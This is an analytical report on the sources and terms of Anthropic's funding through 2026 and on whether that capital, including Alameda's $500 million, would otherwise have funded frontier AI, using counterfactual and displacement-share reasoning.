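# Whether the capital invested in Anthropic would otherwise have funded frontier AI

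## Who has put money into Anthropic, how much and on what terms?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former vice presidents of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, founded it with five others in early 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of language models that answer questions and write text and code. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models as strong, or nearly as strong, as any that exist. Its best-known rivals are OpenAI and Google. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

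By late November 2026, investors had paid Anthropic roughly $259 billion. People who worry about the pace of AI development disagree about the effect of that money. If it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google's own models, it changed who built frontier AI more than how much was built. If it would have gone into bonds or ordinary software companies, it expanded frontier AI development. The answer may well differ for a cryptocurrency exchange investing in 2022, a cloud company in 2023 and a pension fund buying shares in 2026.

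Frontier developers need outside capital to pay for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A developer has to pay for training before the model earns anything. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs, and its operations brought in cash.

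Anthropic still kept raising money because it had signed contracts far larger than its income. Tully counted seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Much of the capital is therefore unspent and meant for future bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, put the money raised by then at $141 billion and the money still on hand at $131 billion.

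### Shares, notes and promises

Most of the money bought equity, or shares in the company. Startups sell shares in rounds named by letter, and each round sets a price for the whole company. The post-money valuation is that price including the new cash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before its Series H round in May 2026. They then invested $65 billion, which gives the $965 billion post-money valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced, and received about 6.7% of the company (65 divided by 965). Only the $65 billion was new cash, because a rise in valuation does not by itself bring a company any money.

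Amazon's first investments in Anthropic were $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, made between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The value of these notes rises with the value of the shares they can become. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) found that at the end of September 2026 Amazon valued its remaining notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion. Revaluations like these also explain most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes reported that $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing notes and similar instruments, not from spending.

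In a primary sale, a company issues new shares and receives the money; in a secondary sale, the money goes to an existing shareholder. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 included both. The company sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each and received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), while existing holders sold another 23.6 million shares for close to $2 billion. In 2024, the estate of the bankrupt exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares to other investors, which gave the company no new money.

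Some of the largest headline figures include money that has only been promised. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Google agreed the same month to invest $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later, also on conditions, according to anthropic-stock.pages.dev, an unofficial tracker. The contracts that Anthropic published with its registration statement let Google tie $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

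The chip designer Broadcom made Anthropic a loan through notes totaling $42 billion at 9% interest. Rijo found that the notes can only be used to settle the rent Anthropic owes Broadcom for equipment, so no cash changes hands.

### The money by date

| Date | Round or deal | Sum ($ billion) | Lead investor or investors | Post-money valuation ($ billion) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | 0.124 | Jaan Tallinn | Not announced | Cash for shares |
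| April 2022 | Series B | 0.58 | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | About 4 | Cash for shares |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Google's early investments | More than 2 | Google | Varied | Cash, for a non-voting stake |
| May 2023 | Series C | 0.45 | Spark Capital | Not announced | Cash for shares |
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon's notes | 8 | Amazon | None set by the notes | Cash, as a convertible loan |
| Early 2024 | Series D | About 0.75 | Menlo Ventures | About 18 | Cash for shares |
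| March 2025 | Series E | 3.5 | Lightspeed | 61.5 | Cash for shares |
| September 2025 | Series F | 13 | ICONIQ | 183 | Cash for shares |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to 15 | Nvidia (up to 10), Microsoft (up to 5) | None set by the promise | Promise, part of it paid in Series G |
| February 2026 | Series G | 30 | GIC and Coatue | 380 | Cash for shares |
| March 2026 | Broadcom's notes | Up to 42 | Broadcom | None | Loan, paid as chip rent |
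| April 2026 | Amazon | 5, then up to 20 | Amazon | Series G shares | 5 in cash, 20 conditional |
| April 2026 | Google | 10, then up to 30 | Google | 350 before the new money | 10 in cash, 30 conditional |
| May 2026 | Series H | 65 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | 965 | Cash for shares, 15 of it promised earlier |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | 91.6 | Public investors | 1,800 to 2,000 expected beforehand | Cash for shares |
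| November 2026 | Private placement at the listing | 26 | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC | Same price as the listing | Cash for non-voting shares |

### Counting each dollar once

The sums in the table add up to about $363 billion, which is some $100 billion too much. The Broadcom notes account for $42 billion of the excess. The rest is money that investors have promised but not yet invested, or money they promised and then invested as part of a later round, which the table therefore counts twice.

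There are three such overlaps. Series G included part of what Microsoft and Nvidia had promised three months earlier, but Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for that part. Series H included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Komo, a company directory and a weak source, attributes the other $10 billion to Google. At the listing, Google's purchase agreement covered about $10 billion of the $26 billion private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Such a purchase reduces what Google still has to provide under its financing agreement.

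Amazon's investment is the best documented, because Amazon reports it. EconoTimes put the total at $18 billion by the end of June 2026, made up of $8 billion in notes, $5 billion in Series G shares and $5 billion in Series H shares. Another $15 billion remained available under a facility that lapses 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's quarterly report as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

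It is unclear whether the $10 billion Google paid in April is the same $10 billion included in Series H or a separate payment. The eight lettered rounds total $113.4 billion. Adding Amazon's notes, Amazon's April purchase and Google's early investments brings the total to a little over $128 billion, about $13 billion short of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz drew from the registration statement. A separate April payment from Google would account for most of that gap. Amazon bought one block of shares on signing and a second in Series H, which suggests Google may have done the same. But Microsoft and Nvidia money that arrived outside Series G could also account for the gap.

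Other counts are lower, at $126.8 billion (PitchBook, 2026) and about $133 billion (InterCapital). The registration statement's figure deserves more weight because the company answers to regulators for what it files, although this report relies on Mowshowitz's reading of the statement. Adding the $117.6 billion that Anthropic received in November 2026 to that figure gives a total of about $259 billion before fees. More than four-fifths of the total arrived in 2026.

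The total also excludes the debt of a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts that debt at about $35 billion. The lenders are paying for Anthropic's compute, but they have no claim on Anthropic's shares.

### Each group's share

| Investor group | Cash paid in ($ billion) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Backers of 2021 and 2022 (safety-minded individuals and the FTX group) | 0.7 | 0.3% |
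| Amazon | 18 | 7% |
| Google | 22 to 32 | 9 to 12% |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and other chip makers | 16 to 31 | 6 to 12% |
| Venture firms, sovereign funds and asset managers | 83 to 98 | 32 to 38% |
| Buyers at the stock market listing | 91.6 | 35% |

Google's range depends on the April payment. The ranges for the chip makers and the venture funds depend on how much of the money Microsoft and Nvidia promised went through Series G, because each dollar is counted in only one group. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested in Series H, but Anthropic did not announce the amounts, which are counted with the venture funds. The six groups must add up to $259 billion, so they can't all be at the extremes of their ranges at once, and the cloud and chip companies together account for between a quarter and a third of the money.

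Amazon and Google are Anthropic's best-known backers, more because they invested early than because of how much they invested. According to projections that EconoTimes reported just before the listing, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards, about twice its share of the cash invested, because it bought when the valuation was low. Amazon's stake carries no ordinary vote, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. To judge where the money would otherwise have gone, cash invested is a better measure than ownership, because a rise in the value of a stake takes no money away from a rival.

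Anthropic's first two rounds make up half of one percent of what it raised before its listing. The first brought in $124 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several others (Anthropic, 2021). The second, a $580 million Series B, followed on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Together they would have covered about eleven days of compute at the rate Anthropic was paying in the spring of 2026.

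Yet those two rounds were the company's only funding until 2023. When Anthropic announced Series B, it had around 40 employees and described a research programme, but it had no product on sale. Series B supplied 82% of the money it had raised by the end of 2022. If the round valued the company at $4 billion, as Longterm Wiki records, investors got about a seventh of Anthropic for $580 million, compared with 0.06% for the same sum in Series H.

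The next outside investors had more evidence to judge Anthropic by. Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom took part in Series C, and by then Claude was a working product. If one fund had dropped out of Series H, the four lead firms could probably have filled its place within days. It is much less clear who would have replaced the lead investor of April 2022, and without that round there might have been no company for Google and Amazon to back a year later. Almost all the money came in 2026, but whether Anthropic would survive to raise it depended on a few people in 2021 and 2022.

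## What does it mean to ask where the money would otherwise have gone?

Any judgment about how much an investor mattered depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Arguments about Anthropic's funding often go wrong because people change different things. One person imagines a world without Anthropic, another that Anthropic turned a particular investor away, and a third that the investor chose not to invest. These scenarios can lead to different answers even for a single investment, such as the $5 billion that Amazon put into Anthropic in April 2026.

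### Three counterfactuals for one payment

If Anthropic had never existed, events would have been different from 2021 onward. Its seven founders might have stayed at OpenAI or started other companies. Amazon, looking for a developer to back in 2023, might have chosen a start-up such as Inflection or xAI, or might have found nobody close enough to OpenAI to be worth billions. Amazon would also not have had Anthropic's orders for its chips, and there would have been no competition from Claude. Amazon's accounts for April 2026 don't contain enough information to work out the effect of all these changes.

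Now suppose that Anthropic existed but refused the $5 billion. Amazon would still have wanted a stake in a leading developer and had the cash to buy one. Earlier in 2026 it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so it might plausibly have bought a slightly larger stake there. Anthropic would have had little trouble raising $5 billion elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported, six days before the Amazon deal, that several investors had offered money at a valuation of about $800 billion or more and that Anthropic had so far resisted the offers.

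Amazon paid much less than that, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At that price $5 billion buys 1.4% of the company (5 divided by 355), compared with 0.6% at $800 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price because Amazon also supplied scarce compute. The News' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* described the company as rushing to secure capacity at the time. Alternatively, Amazon may have had some claim to the price of February's Series G, which was the same. If compute was the reason, refusing Amazon would have deprived Anthropic of capacity that another investor's cash could not quickly replace.

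Halstead's *Is impact investing impactful?* uses "additionality" to mean the difference an investment makes to a company's performance, and treats non-monetary support as a separate way to have an effect. Amazon's $5 billion may have had little additionality as cash but a lot as part of a compute deal.

Finally, suppose that Amazon had declined to invest. It would have kept the same $5 billion, but how it used the money would depend on why it declined. The money would probably have stayed in frontier AI if Amazon had come to prefer OpenAI, but probably not if Amazon had decided that AI companies were overpriced. Other investors might also have taken the decision as a bad sign about Anthropic, since Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud and can see how much customers use it. Anthropic would then have had more trouble replacing the money than if it had turned Amazon down.

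Of these comparisons, refusal works best for tracing an investor's money because it leaves the investor's interest in funding AI unchanged. But the claim that Anthropic sped up AI development is about a world without Anthropic. Someone can be right that Amazon would have bought more of OpenAI in 2026 and still be wrong about how Anthropic's founding affected the industry.

### Where the money could have gone

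The displacement share is the part of an investment in Anthropic that would otherwise have funded other frontier AI work. Some alternative destinations clearly count toward it, but whether others count depends on where the money would have gone next.

| Destination | Example | Part of the displacement share? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | New shares in OpenAI | Yes |
| In-house models | Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova | Yes |
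| Chips and data centres rented to others | Servers in Amazon's cloud | Only as far as frontier developers rent them |
| AI away from the frontier | A start-up that reads medical scans | No |
| Other assets | Government bonds or property | No |
| Charity | Grants for global health | No |
| Returned cash | Dividends and share buybacks | Only as far as shareholders put it into frontier AI |

Buying existing shares on the stock market complicates the table because it is a secondary sale. If a fund buys Nvidia shares this way, the money goes to the seller, who may use it to buy bonds or a house.

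A very large company that kept its cash instead of investing it in Anthropic might not have spent much more on its own AI. A contributor to the forum discussion *Ethical AI investments?* argues that Google is probably already spending as much on AI research as it can spend effectively, and that it is limited more by a shortage of talent than of money. Amazon's position may be similar. The News reported that Amazon expected about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, largely for AI, and $5 billion is 2.5% of that. Another $5 billion would have gone to shareholders or stayed in the bank if Amazon's managers had already approved every AI project they thought worthwhile, but it would have paid for one more project if they were choosing between projects for lack of cash.

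### Counting what is added

The net addition is the amount by which total frontier AI spending ends up higher than it would have been without the investment. Call the investment I, the displacement share d, and everyone else's response R. Then:

**Net addition = I(1 − d) + R**

If a $100 million investment has a displacement share of 0.7, Anthropic gains $100 million and other frontier AI work loses $70 million. Total funding for frontier AI therefore rises by $30 million, before anyone responds to the investment.

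Suppose the rival that lost the $70 million replaces $15 million of it with money from people who would otherwise have bought bonds. R is then +15, and the net addition is $45 million. Now suppose instead that Anthropic could have raised $10 million from such people if this investor had stayed away. Because the investor's money replaced theirs, that $10 million stayed in bonds. R is then −10, and the net addition is $20 million.

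Knowing an investor's next choice is therefore not enough. It doesn't even determine d, because the money can reach a rival only if the rival is willing to sell more shares. A rival that loses one investor may also find another. The effect of replacing lost investors can be very large, as the same $100 million example shows when each company can replace either all of a lost investor's money or none of it, using sources outside frontier AI.

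| Could Anthropic have replaced the investor? | Could the rival replace its lost money? | R ($ million) | Net addition ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 30 |
| No | Yes | +70 | 100 |
| Yes | No | −100 | −70 |
| Yes | Yes | −30 | 0 |

The investor's preferences are the same in every row, but the result ranges from a $100 million increase to a $70 million decrease. The decrease occurs because Anthropic would have raised its $100 million anyway, so the investment's only lasting effect is to reduce the rival's funding. When both companies can replace any investor, their plans determine how much they raise in total, regardless of who the shareholders are.

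R also includes rivals' decisions to spend more to keep up, which economists study with models of research races. The net addition is a sum of money, so when chips are scarce, some of it may raise chip prices without increasing the number of chips in use.

### When a company barely notices a lost investor

Economists have studied replacement mostly through divestment, where investors sell shares in companies whose business they object to. The sellers attract buyers by accepting a lower price. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, so fewer projects look worth doing and the company grows more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on how far the price has to fall to attract buyers.

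Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, compared a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold a targeted group of companies. They found that the refusal raises the targeted companies' cost of capital, relative to other companies', by approximately:

**MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, and so measures how much stock needs new owners. γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold the shares, so γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of their wealth to that of the remaining investors. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of the rest. If the two groups' returns move almost together, the remaining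 investors can swap one group's shares for the other's at little extra risk, so they will do it for a small discount.

Berk and van Binsbergen used a premium of 6% and treated the US companies that the index firm FTSE excludes from its socially screened index as the targeted companies. Those companies made up 27% of the market, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. Socially screened funds held about 2% of mutual fund money. With these numbers, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or about $440,000 a year on $10 billion of capital. If a third of all investors refused to hold the shares, the effect would be only 10.6 basis points.

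Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices rose by 0.24% when companies entered the screened index, which was not distinguishable from zero. They concluded that divestment changes the cost of capital too little to affect companies' real investment decisions. The same arithmetic applies to buying, so one more willing buyer of a large listed company's shares makes almost no difference to what the company can afford.

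Anthropic's stock market listing came fairly close to these conditions. Investors placed nearly $500 billion of orders for an offering that raised $81.3 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*). The orders were not binding, and fund managers ask for more than they want because they expect the banks to fill only part of each order. But even if only a third of that amount was real demand, it would have covered the offering about twice.

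The banks' behaviour is better evidence than the orders, because the banks risked an embarrassing fall in the share price on the first day. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the offering grew from 825 million to 980 million shares and was priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, a wealth manager, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Anthropic could do without that buyer, and probably without any other single fund.

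If every pension fund and asset manager had stayed away, Anthropic could not have replaced them, because few people with enough money would have been left. In the formula, γ is the share of wealth that leaves, and γ/(1 − γ) is 0.5 when a third leaves, 9 when 90% leaves and 99 when 99% leaves. Because this ratio grows faster than γ, a result about one buyer, or 2% of buyers, can't simply be multiplied up to cover a whole class of investors.

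Other research suggests that replacement is incomplete even among listed companies. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates that when other investors trade less aggressively, large US investors respond by trading more aggressively, but this offsets only two-thirds of the original change. The estimate covers trading in existing shares, so it is a loose guide to how easily a company can sell new ones, but it is evidence against assuming that another investor will always replace one who withdraws.

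The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more favourable to divestment. He argues in *Analyzing divestment* (2019) that withdrawing the first dollar from a harmful company is extremely effective because it costs the investor so little. Christiano compares the effect on the company with the investor's sacrifice, while Berk and van Binsbergen measure the effect itself. Selling a few shares can therefore be worthwhile for someone who wants less AI development, even if it makes no visible difference to how much a developer spends.

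### Why a young private company is different

Berk and van Binsbergen assume that anyone willing to hold a share can buy it, and that investors spread their money across the whole market. Neither was true of Anthropic in 2022. Ordinary funds could not buy its shares on an exchange, and there were few potential private buyers. Most of the wealth that replaces a missing investor's money in their formula therefore could not have been invested in Anthropic.

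The shares also had few close substitutes, though this is a less serious problem than the small number of possible buyers. Setting the correlation to zero in the main estimate, which treats the targeted shares as having nothing in common with the rest of the market, raises the effect from 0.44 to only about 3.3 basis points. But when one investor makes up most of the market for a company's shares, a modest discount may not attract any others.

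A start-up with no revenue closes if it can't raise its next round, so describing the danger as a higher cost of capital is also wrong. That description fits a large company, which drops its least promising project when capital becomes slightly more expensive.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models this danger as "financing risk", the risk that later investors will not fund a company even though its prospects have not changed. In one example, a company spends $1 on a 50% chance of earning $4 and, if that fails, can spend another $1 to try again with the same odds. Its expected value after costs is $1.50. If nobody will fund the second attempt, the company is worth only $1, a third less, even though its technology is just as good.

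This risk exists even when capital is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume there is enough capital for every worthwhile project, yet each investor must still guess whether others will fund the next stage. Investors can address this by giving the company a lot of money at the start, but they then lose the chance to stop if early results are poor. That chance is worth most in the most novel companies, so those companies suffer most from financing risk. Anthropic fit this description well in early 2022, when it had no product on sale and would need far more money later.

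There is evidence of the same problem in real start-ups. *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (Townsend, 2015) studied companies outside information technology whose venture investors also owned internet companies when the technology bubble collapsed. These companies' chance of raising more money fell significantly more than that of other non-IT companies. The difference doesn't seem to be due to these companies being weaker, because when several venture firms had backed the same company, those with more internet investments were less likely to join its next round. If start-ups could easily replace an investor, an investor's losses elsewhere would not have hurt them this much.

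This evidence suggests that Anthropic's early investors were harder to replace than the funds that invested in 2026. It does not prove that any particular early investor was irreplaceable, because Townsend measured an average across many companies, some of which found new backers.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

An investor's other purchases at the time are usually the best guide to where its money would otherwise have gone, because the same managers were judging the same market with the same cash. In 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion when certain conditions were met. It was also building its Nova models and buying data centre equipment on a huge scale. Amazon would therefore probably have kept much of its Anthropic money in AI. It is harder to tell which AI project would have received the money, because Amazon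 was already funding all of these and may not have had to give up one to pay for another.

The next best evidence is what an investor did when free to choose. Many investors are not free. For example, a venture fund that has promised its clients to buy technology start-ups can't put their money into government bonds. The investors whom Anthropic resisted in April 2026 had money to spend and were known to want a stake in Anthropic, as were the bidders who received fewer shares than they ordered at the listing. Tracking where they put the money instead would come close to measuring the displacement share directly. But some of the April investors probably just held their money for Series H a month later, and the padding in the listing orders hides how much cash the bidders had. Purchases made at the same time are a better guide, because prices and news also change between one decision and the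 next.

Events that cut off or release money resemble natural experiments, but they are rare and tend to change several things at once. One nearly occurred in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google give up its stakes in AI companies that might compete in search. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, Anthropic told the court that a forced, rapid sale could lower its market value and make it harder to raise capital. The department dropped the demand in March 2025. By then Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic and owned about 10% of it, GZERO Media reported.

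The forced sale would have been a secondary sale, in which Google sold its existing shares to other investors, so the sale itself would not have changed how much money Anthropic had. Google's next purchase would also have been hard to interpret, because an order aimed at its AI investments would have discouraged it from buying into another AI start-up.

Stated reasons deserve less weight, since the people who give them usually want something. Anthropic also told the court that the restrictions would hand an "unjustified windfall" to OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. This claim about displacement may be correct, but Anthropic stood to lose from the restrictions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview that Amazon quotes that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners". His remark explains why Amazon wanted OpenAI shares, but it doesn't show whether Amazon would have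 bought more of them if it could not have bought Anthropic's.

Most claims about a world without Anthropic depend on guesses, because we often have no evidence of what investors would otherwise have done with their money. Some people think Amazon would have put its billions into a developer less concerned with safety. Others doubt that any other start-up of 2023 could have competed with OpenAI, which would have left Amazon with no one to invest in. Both guesses are reasonable. A list of the other developers Amazon approached that year would help more than further argument in deciding between them.

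## Would FTX and Alameda have backed another AI company?

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded them for its own profit. Alameda put $500 million into Anthropic, which was 86% of the company's Series B and 71% of everything it had raised by the end of 2022. Very little of that money would otherwise have gone to a rival developer. Alameda's other large investments were mostly in cryptocurrency and finance, and most of the $500 million belonged to FTX's customers.

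### When Alameda invested

Alameda invested through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which an investor pays first and receives shares when the company next sells them at a set price. Sources disagree about the date. Unchained reported that lawyers for FTX's bankrupt estate told the court an Alameda subsidiary paid the $500 million in October 2021. Prosecutors in Bankman-Fried's criminal case dated the investment to April 2022 in a letter to the judge, *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023).

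The contract's history explains both dates. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), under which the estate sold shares, lists a SAFE dated 5 October 2021 and amendments dated 4 March and 27 April 2022. The Alameda subsidiary that held the stake was later renamed Clifton Bay. Anthropic announced its Series B two days after the second amendment, and the estate eventually sold Series B shares.

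Alameda therefore signed in October 2021, but the payment date is less certain. April 2022 seems more likely because prosecutors had traced the payment through bank records, while the estate's lawyers may have used the contract date.

The signing matters more to the counterfactual than the payment, because Bankman-Fried had already chosen Anthropic when the deal was signed. Anthropic was then less than a year old, and Inflection and Adept, two AI start-ups that raised large sums in 2022, had not yet launched.

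### What else Alameda bought

In December 2022 the Financial Times published a list of the group's investments. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) describes some 500 holdings worth more than $5.4 billion, while *Analysis of Alameda's and FTX's Venture Portfolio* (The Block, 2022) counts 473 worth about $5.3 billion. O'Brien warns that nobody outside the group could confirm that the list was accurate or complete. The list's entry for Anthropic, however, matches the court records.

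| Investment | Sum ($ million) | Share of $5.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin miner | 1,152 | 21% |
| Outside funds | 1,110 | 21% |
| Exchanges, bought whole or in part | 613 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 500 | 9% |
| Digital tokens | 300 | 6% |
| Everything else | 1,725 | 32% |

The rows for funds, exchanges and tokens cover only the hundred or so largest entries, so smaller purchases of the same types fall under "everything else".

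Alameda invested $100 million in the bitcoin mining company Genesis Digital Assets in August 2021, $550 million in January 2022, and $250 million in each of February and April, according to O'Brien. Bloomberg's *Alameda Bet Big on Crypto Miner Genesis Before Sector Implosion* (2022) reported that Alameda kept investing as the price of bitcoin fell and energy costs soared. Alameda invested more than $1 billion of this after it had signed with Anthropic, so its commitment to Anthropic did not stop it from making other investments.

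Anthropic is the only one of the hundred or so largest holdings labelled "AI". Every smaller holding is worth about $4 million or less, which rules out another large investment in a frontier developer unless the list omits it. O'Brien found one more AI company among the group's European holdings, a British start-up called Aligned AI. It received $146,000 in January 2022, and Anthropic received more than 3,000 times as much.

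Some of the $1.1 billion that FTX and Alameda put into outside funds may have reached AI companies. Modulo Capital, a trading firm, received $400 million, and several of the other funds specialised in crypto. The most likely routes to AI were two Sequoia funds, which received $100 million each, and the venture firm K5 Global, which received $300 million.

If Alameda had instead spread the $500 million it invested in Anthropic across its other investments in proportion to their size, Sequoia and K5 would have received about $51 million (500/4,900 × 500). The displacement share would be about 10% if they had put all of that into frontier developers, which diversified investors would be very unlikely to do, and about 1% if they had put in a tenth.

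Other crypto firms also tended to invest in businesses related to crypto. *From FTX to Coinbase ventures* (Roberts, 2023) describes the portfolio of Celsius, another bankrupt crypto firm, as start-ups in trading tools, treasury management, bitcoin mining and similar businesses. But an average across Alameda's portfolio may be a poor guide to what Bankman-Fried would have done with this $500 million, because a crypto trader who makes one enormous investment in AI probably has a special reason for it.

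### If the aim was to reduce AI risk

Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. Anthropic presented itself as a safety research company, which most likely explains Alameda's interest. If Anthropic had refused the money, Bankman-Fried might have looked for another way to support AI safety.

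He would have had few ways to do so on this scale. Among developers, OpenAI was the nearest alternative, but Microsoft already backed it and Anthropic's founders had just left it. Safety research cost less than training large models, and the organisations doing it were small. The published list labels a few investments "Foundation", and these appear to have had a charitable purpose. They include $10 million each for Helix Nanotechnologies and the mobile money company Wave, and $6 million for the biotechnology start-up Alvea. Anthropic's share was equal to fifty investments of $10 million.

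A grant would also have left Alameda with nothing to sell. Anthropic shares counted as an asset, which mattered to a firm with large debts. Safety research might have received tens of millions of dollars more, but it seems unlikely that it would have received most of the $500 million.

There is also reason to doubt how much the charitable motive counted. After FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried in private messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He answered that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot", according to White's *The FTX trial, day eleven*. His lawyers later wanted to tell the jury how much the Anthropic stake had gained, as evidence that Alameda invested well, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*. Bankman-Fried was in serious trouble both times, so neither statement settles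 the matter. If profit was the main aim, the rest of the portfolio is a better guide to where the money would have gone, and it suggests bitcoin mining and exchanges.

The chance that Bankman-Fried would have bought into another frontier developer is therefore small but not zero. A one in ten chance that all $500 million would have gone to a rival would give an expected displacement share of 10%, the same as the most generous estimate from the fund holdings.

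### Whose money it was

At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, prosecutors called Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame who had traced FTX's and Alameda's payments. For each payment, Easton worked back through the bank accounts and separated customer deposits from other money coming in. Any part of a payment that the other money could not cover must have come from customers. For example, Alameda invested $300 million in K5, but only $127 million of other money had entered the accounts, so at least $173 million must have come from customers.

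White reported Easton's finding that at least $384 million of the $500 million invested in Anthropic must have been customer money. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a court filing by FTX customers who claimed the Anthropic shares as their own property, put the figure at the full $500 million. The filing included the trial transcript, in which Easton also described a message from Bankman-Fried about the need to wire the money to Anthropic.

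The defence replied that dollars are interchangeable, so nobody can know which dollar in an account paid for what. White points out that this argument works only if the account holder had enough other money to cover the purchase. FTX could not cover what it owed. At the worst point, customers had deposited more than $11 billion and FTX had $2 billion on hand, according to DL News' *Alameda, FTX spending spree 'must have come from customer funds'*. Easton also gave examples of spending that FTX could have covered itself, according to PYMNTS's *Accounting Witness Testifies Bankman-Fried Treated Customer Billions as Piggy Bank*. In November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

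Bankman-Fried could therefore have left the money with the customers instead of investing it in Anthropic. They had deposited it to trade cryptocurrencies, and few of them could have bought shares in a private AI company. If he had left it with them, almost none of it would have reached frontier AI.

That world differs from one in which Anthropic refused the investment, because a refusal would not have made Bankman-Fried more careful. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he wanted to put another $3 billion into venture investments. She found that Alameda would certainly be unable to repay its debts if markets worsened and its loan terms stayed the same. Bankman-Fried went ahead anyway, according to Blockworks' *Ellison*.

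Ellison also testified that Alameda took around $14 billion from customers in total. A firm that can keep drawing on customers' deposits has no fixed investment budget, so if Alameda had not put $500 million into Anthropic, it would not necessarily have invested that money elsewhere. FTX's shortfall might just have been smaller for a while. DL News reported that the group also used customers' crypto to repay lenders, and the $500 million could easily have been used for that too.

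### Could Anthropic have found $500 million elsewhere?

The net addition also depends on whether Anthropic could have replaced Alameda's $500 million. In the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that was an extraordinary amount for an AI start-up without a product. Three other AI start-ups' funding rounds that became public between February and May totaled $415 million, less than Alameda alone invested in Anthropic. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, announced $125 million in February; Adept, whose founders included former Google researchers, announced $65 million in April; and a securities filing in May showed $225 million for Inflection, whose founders included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman.

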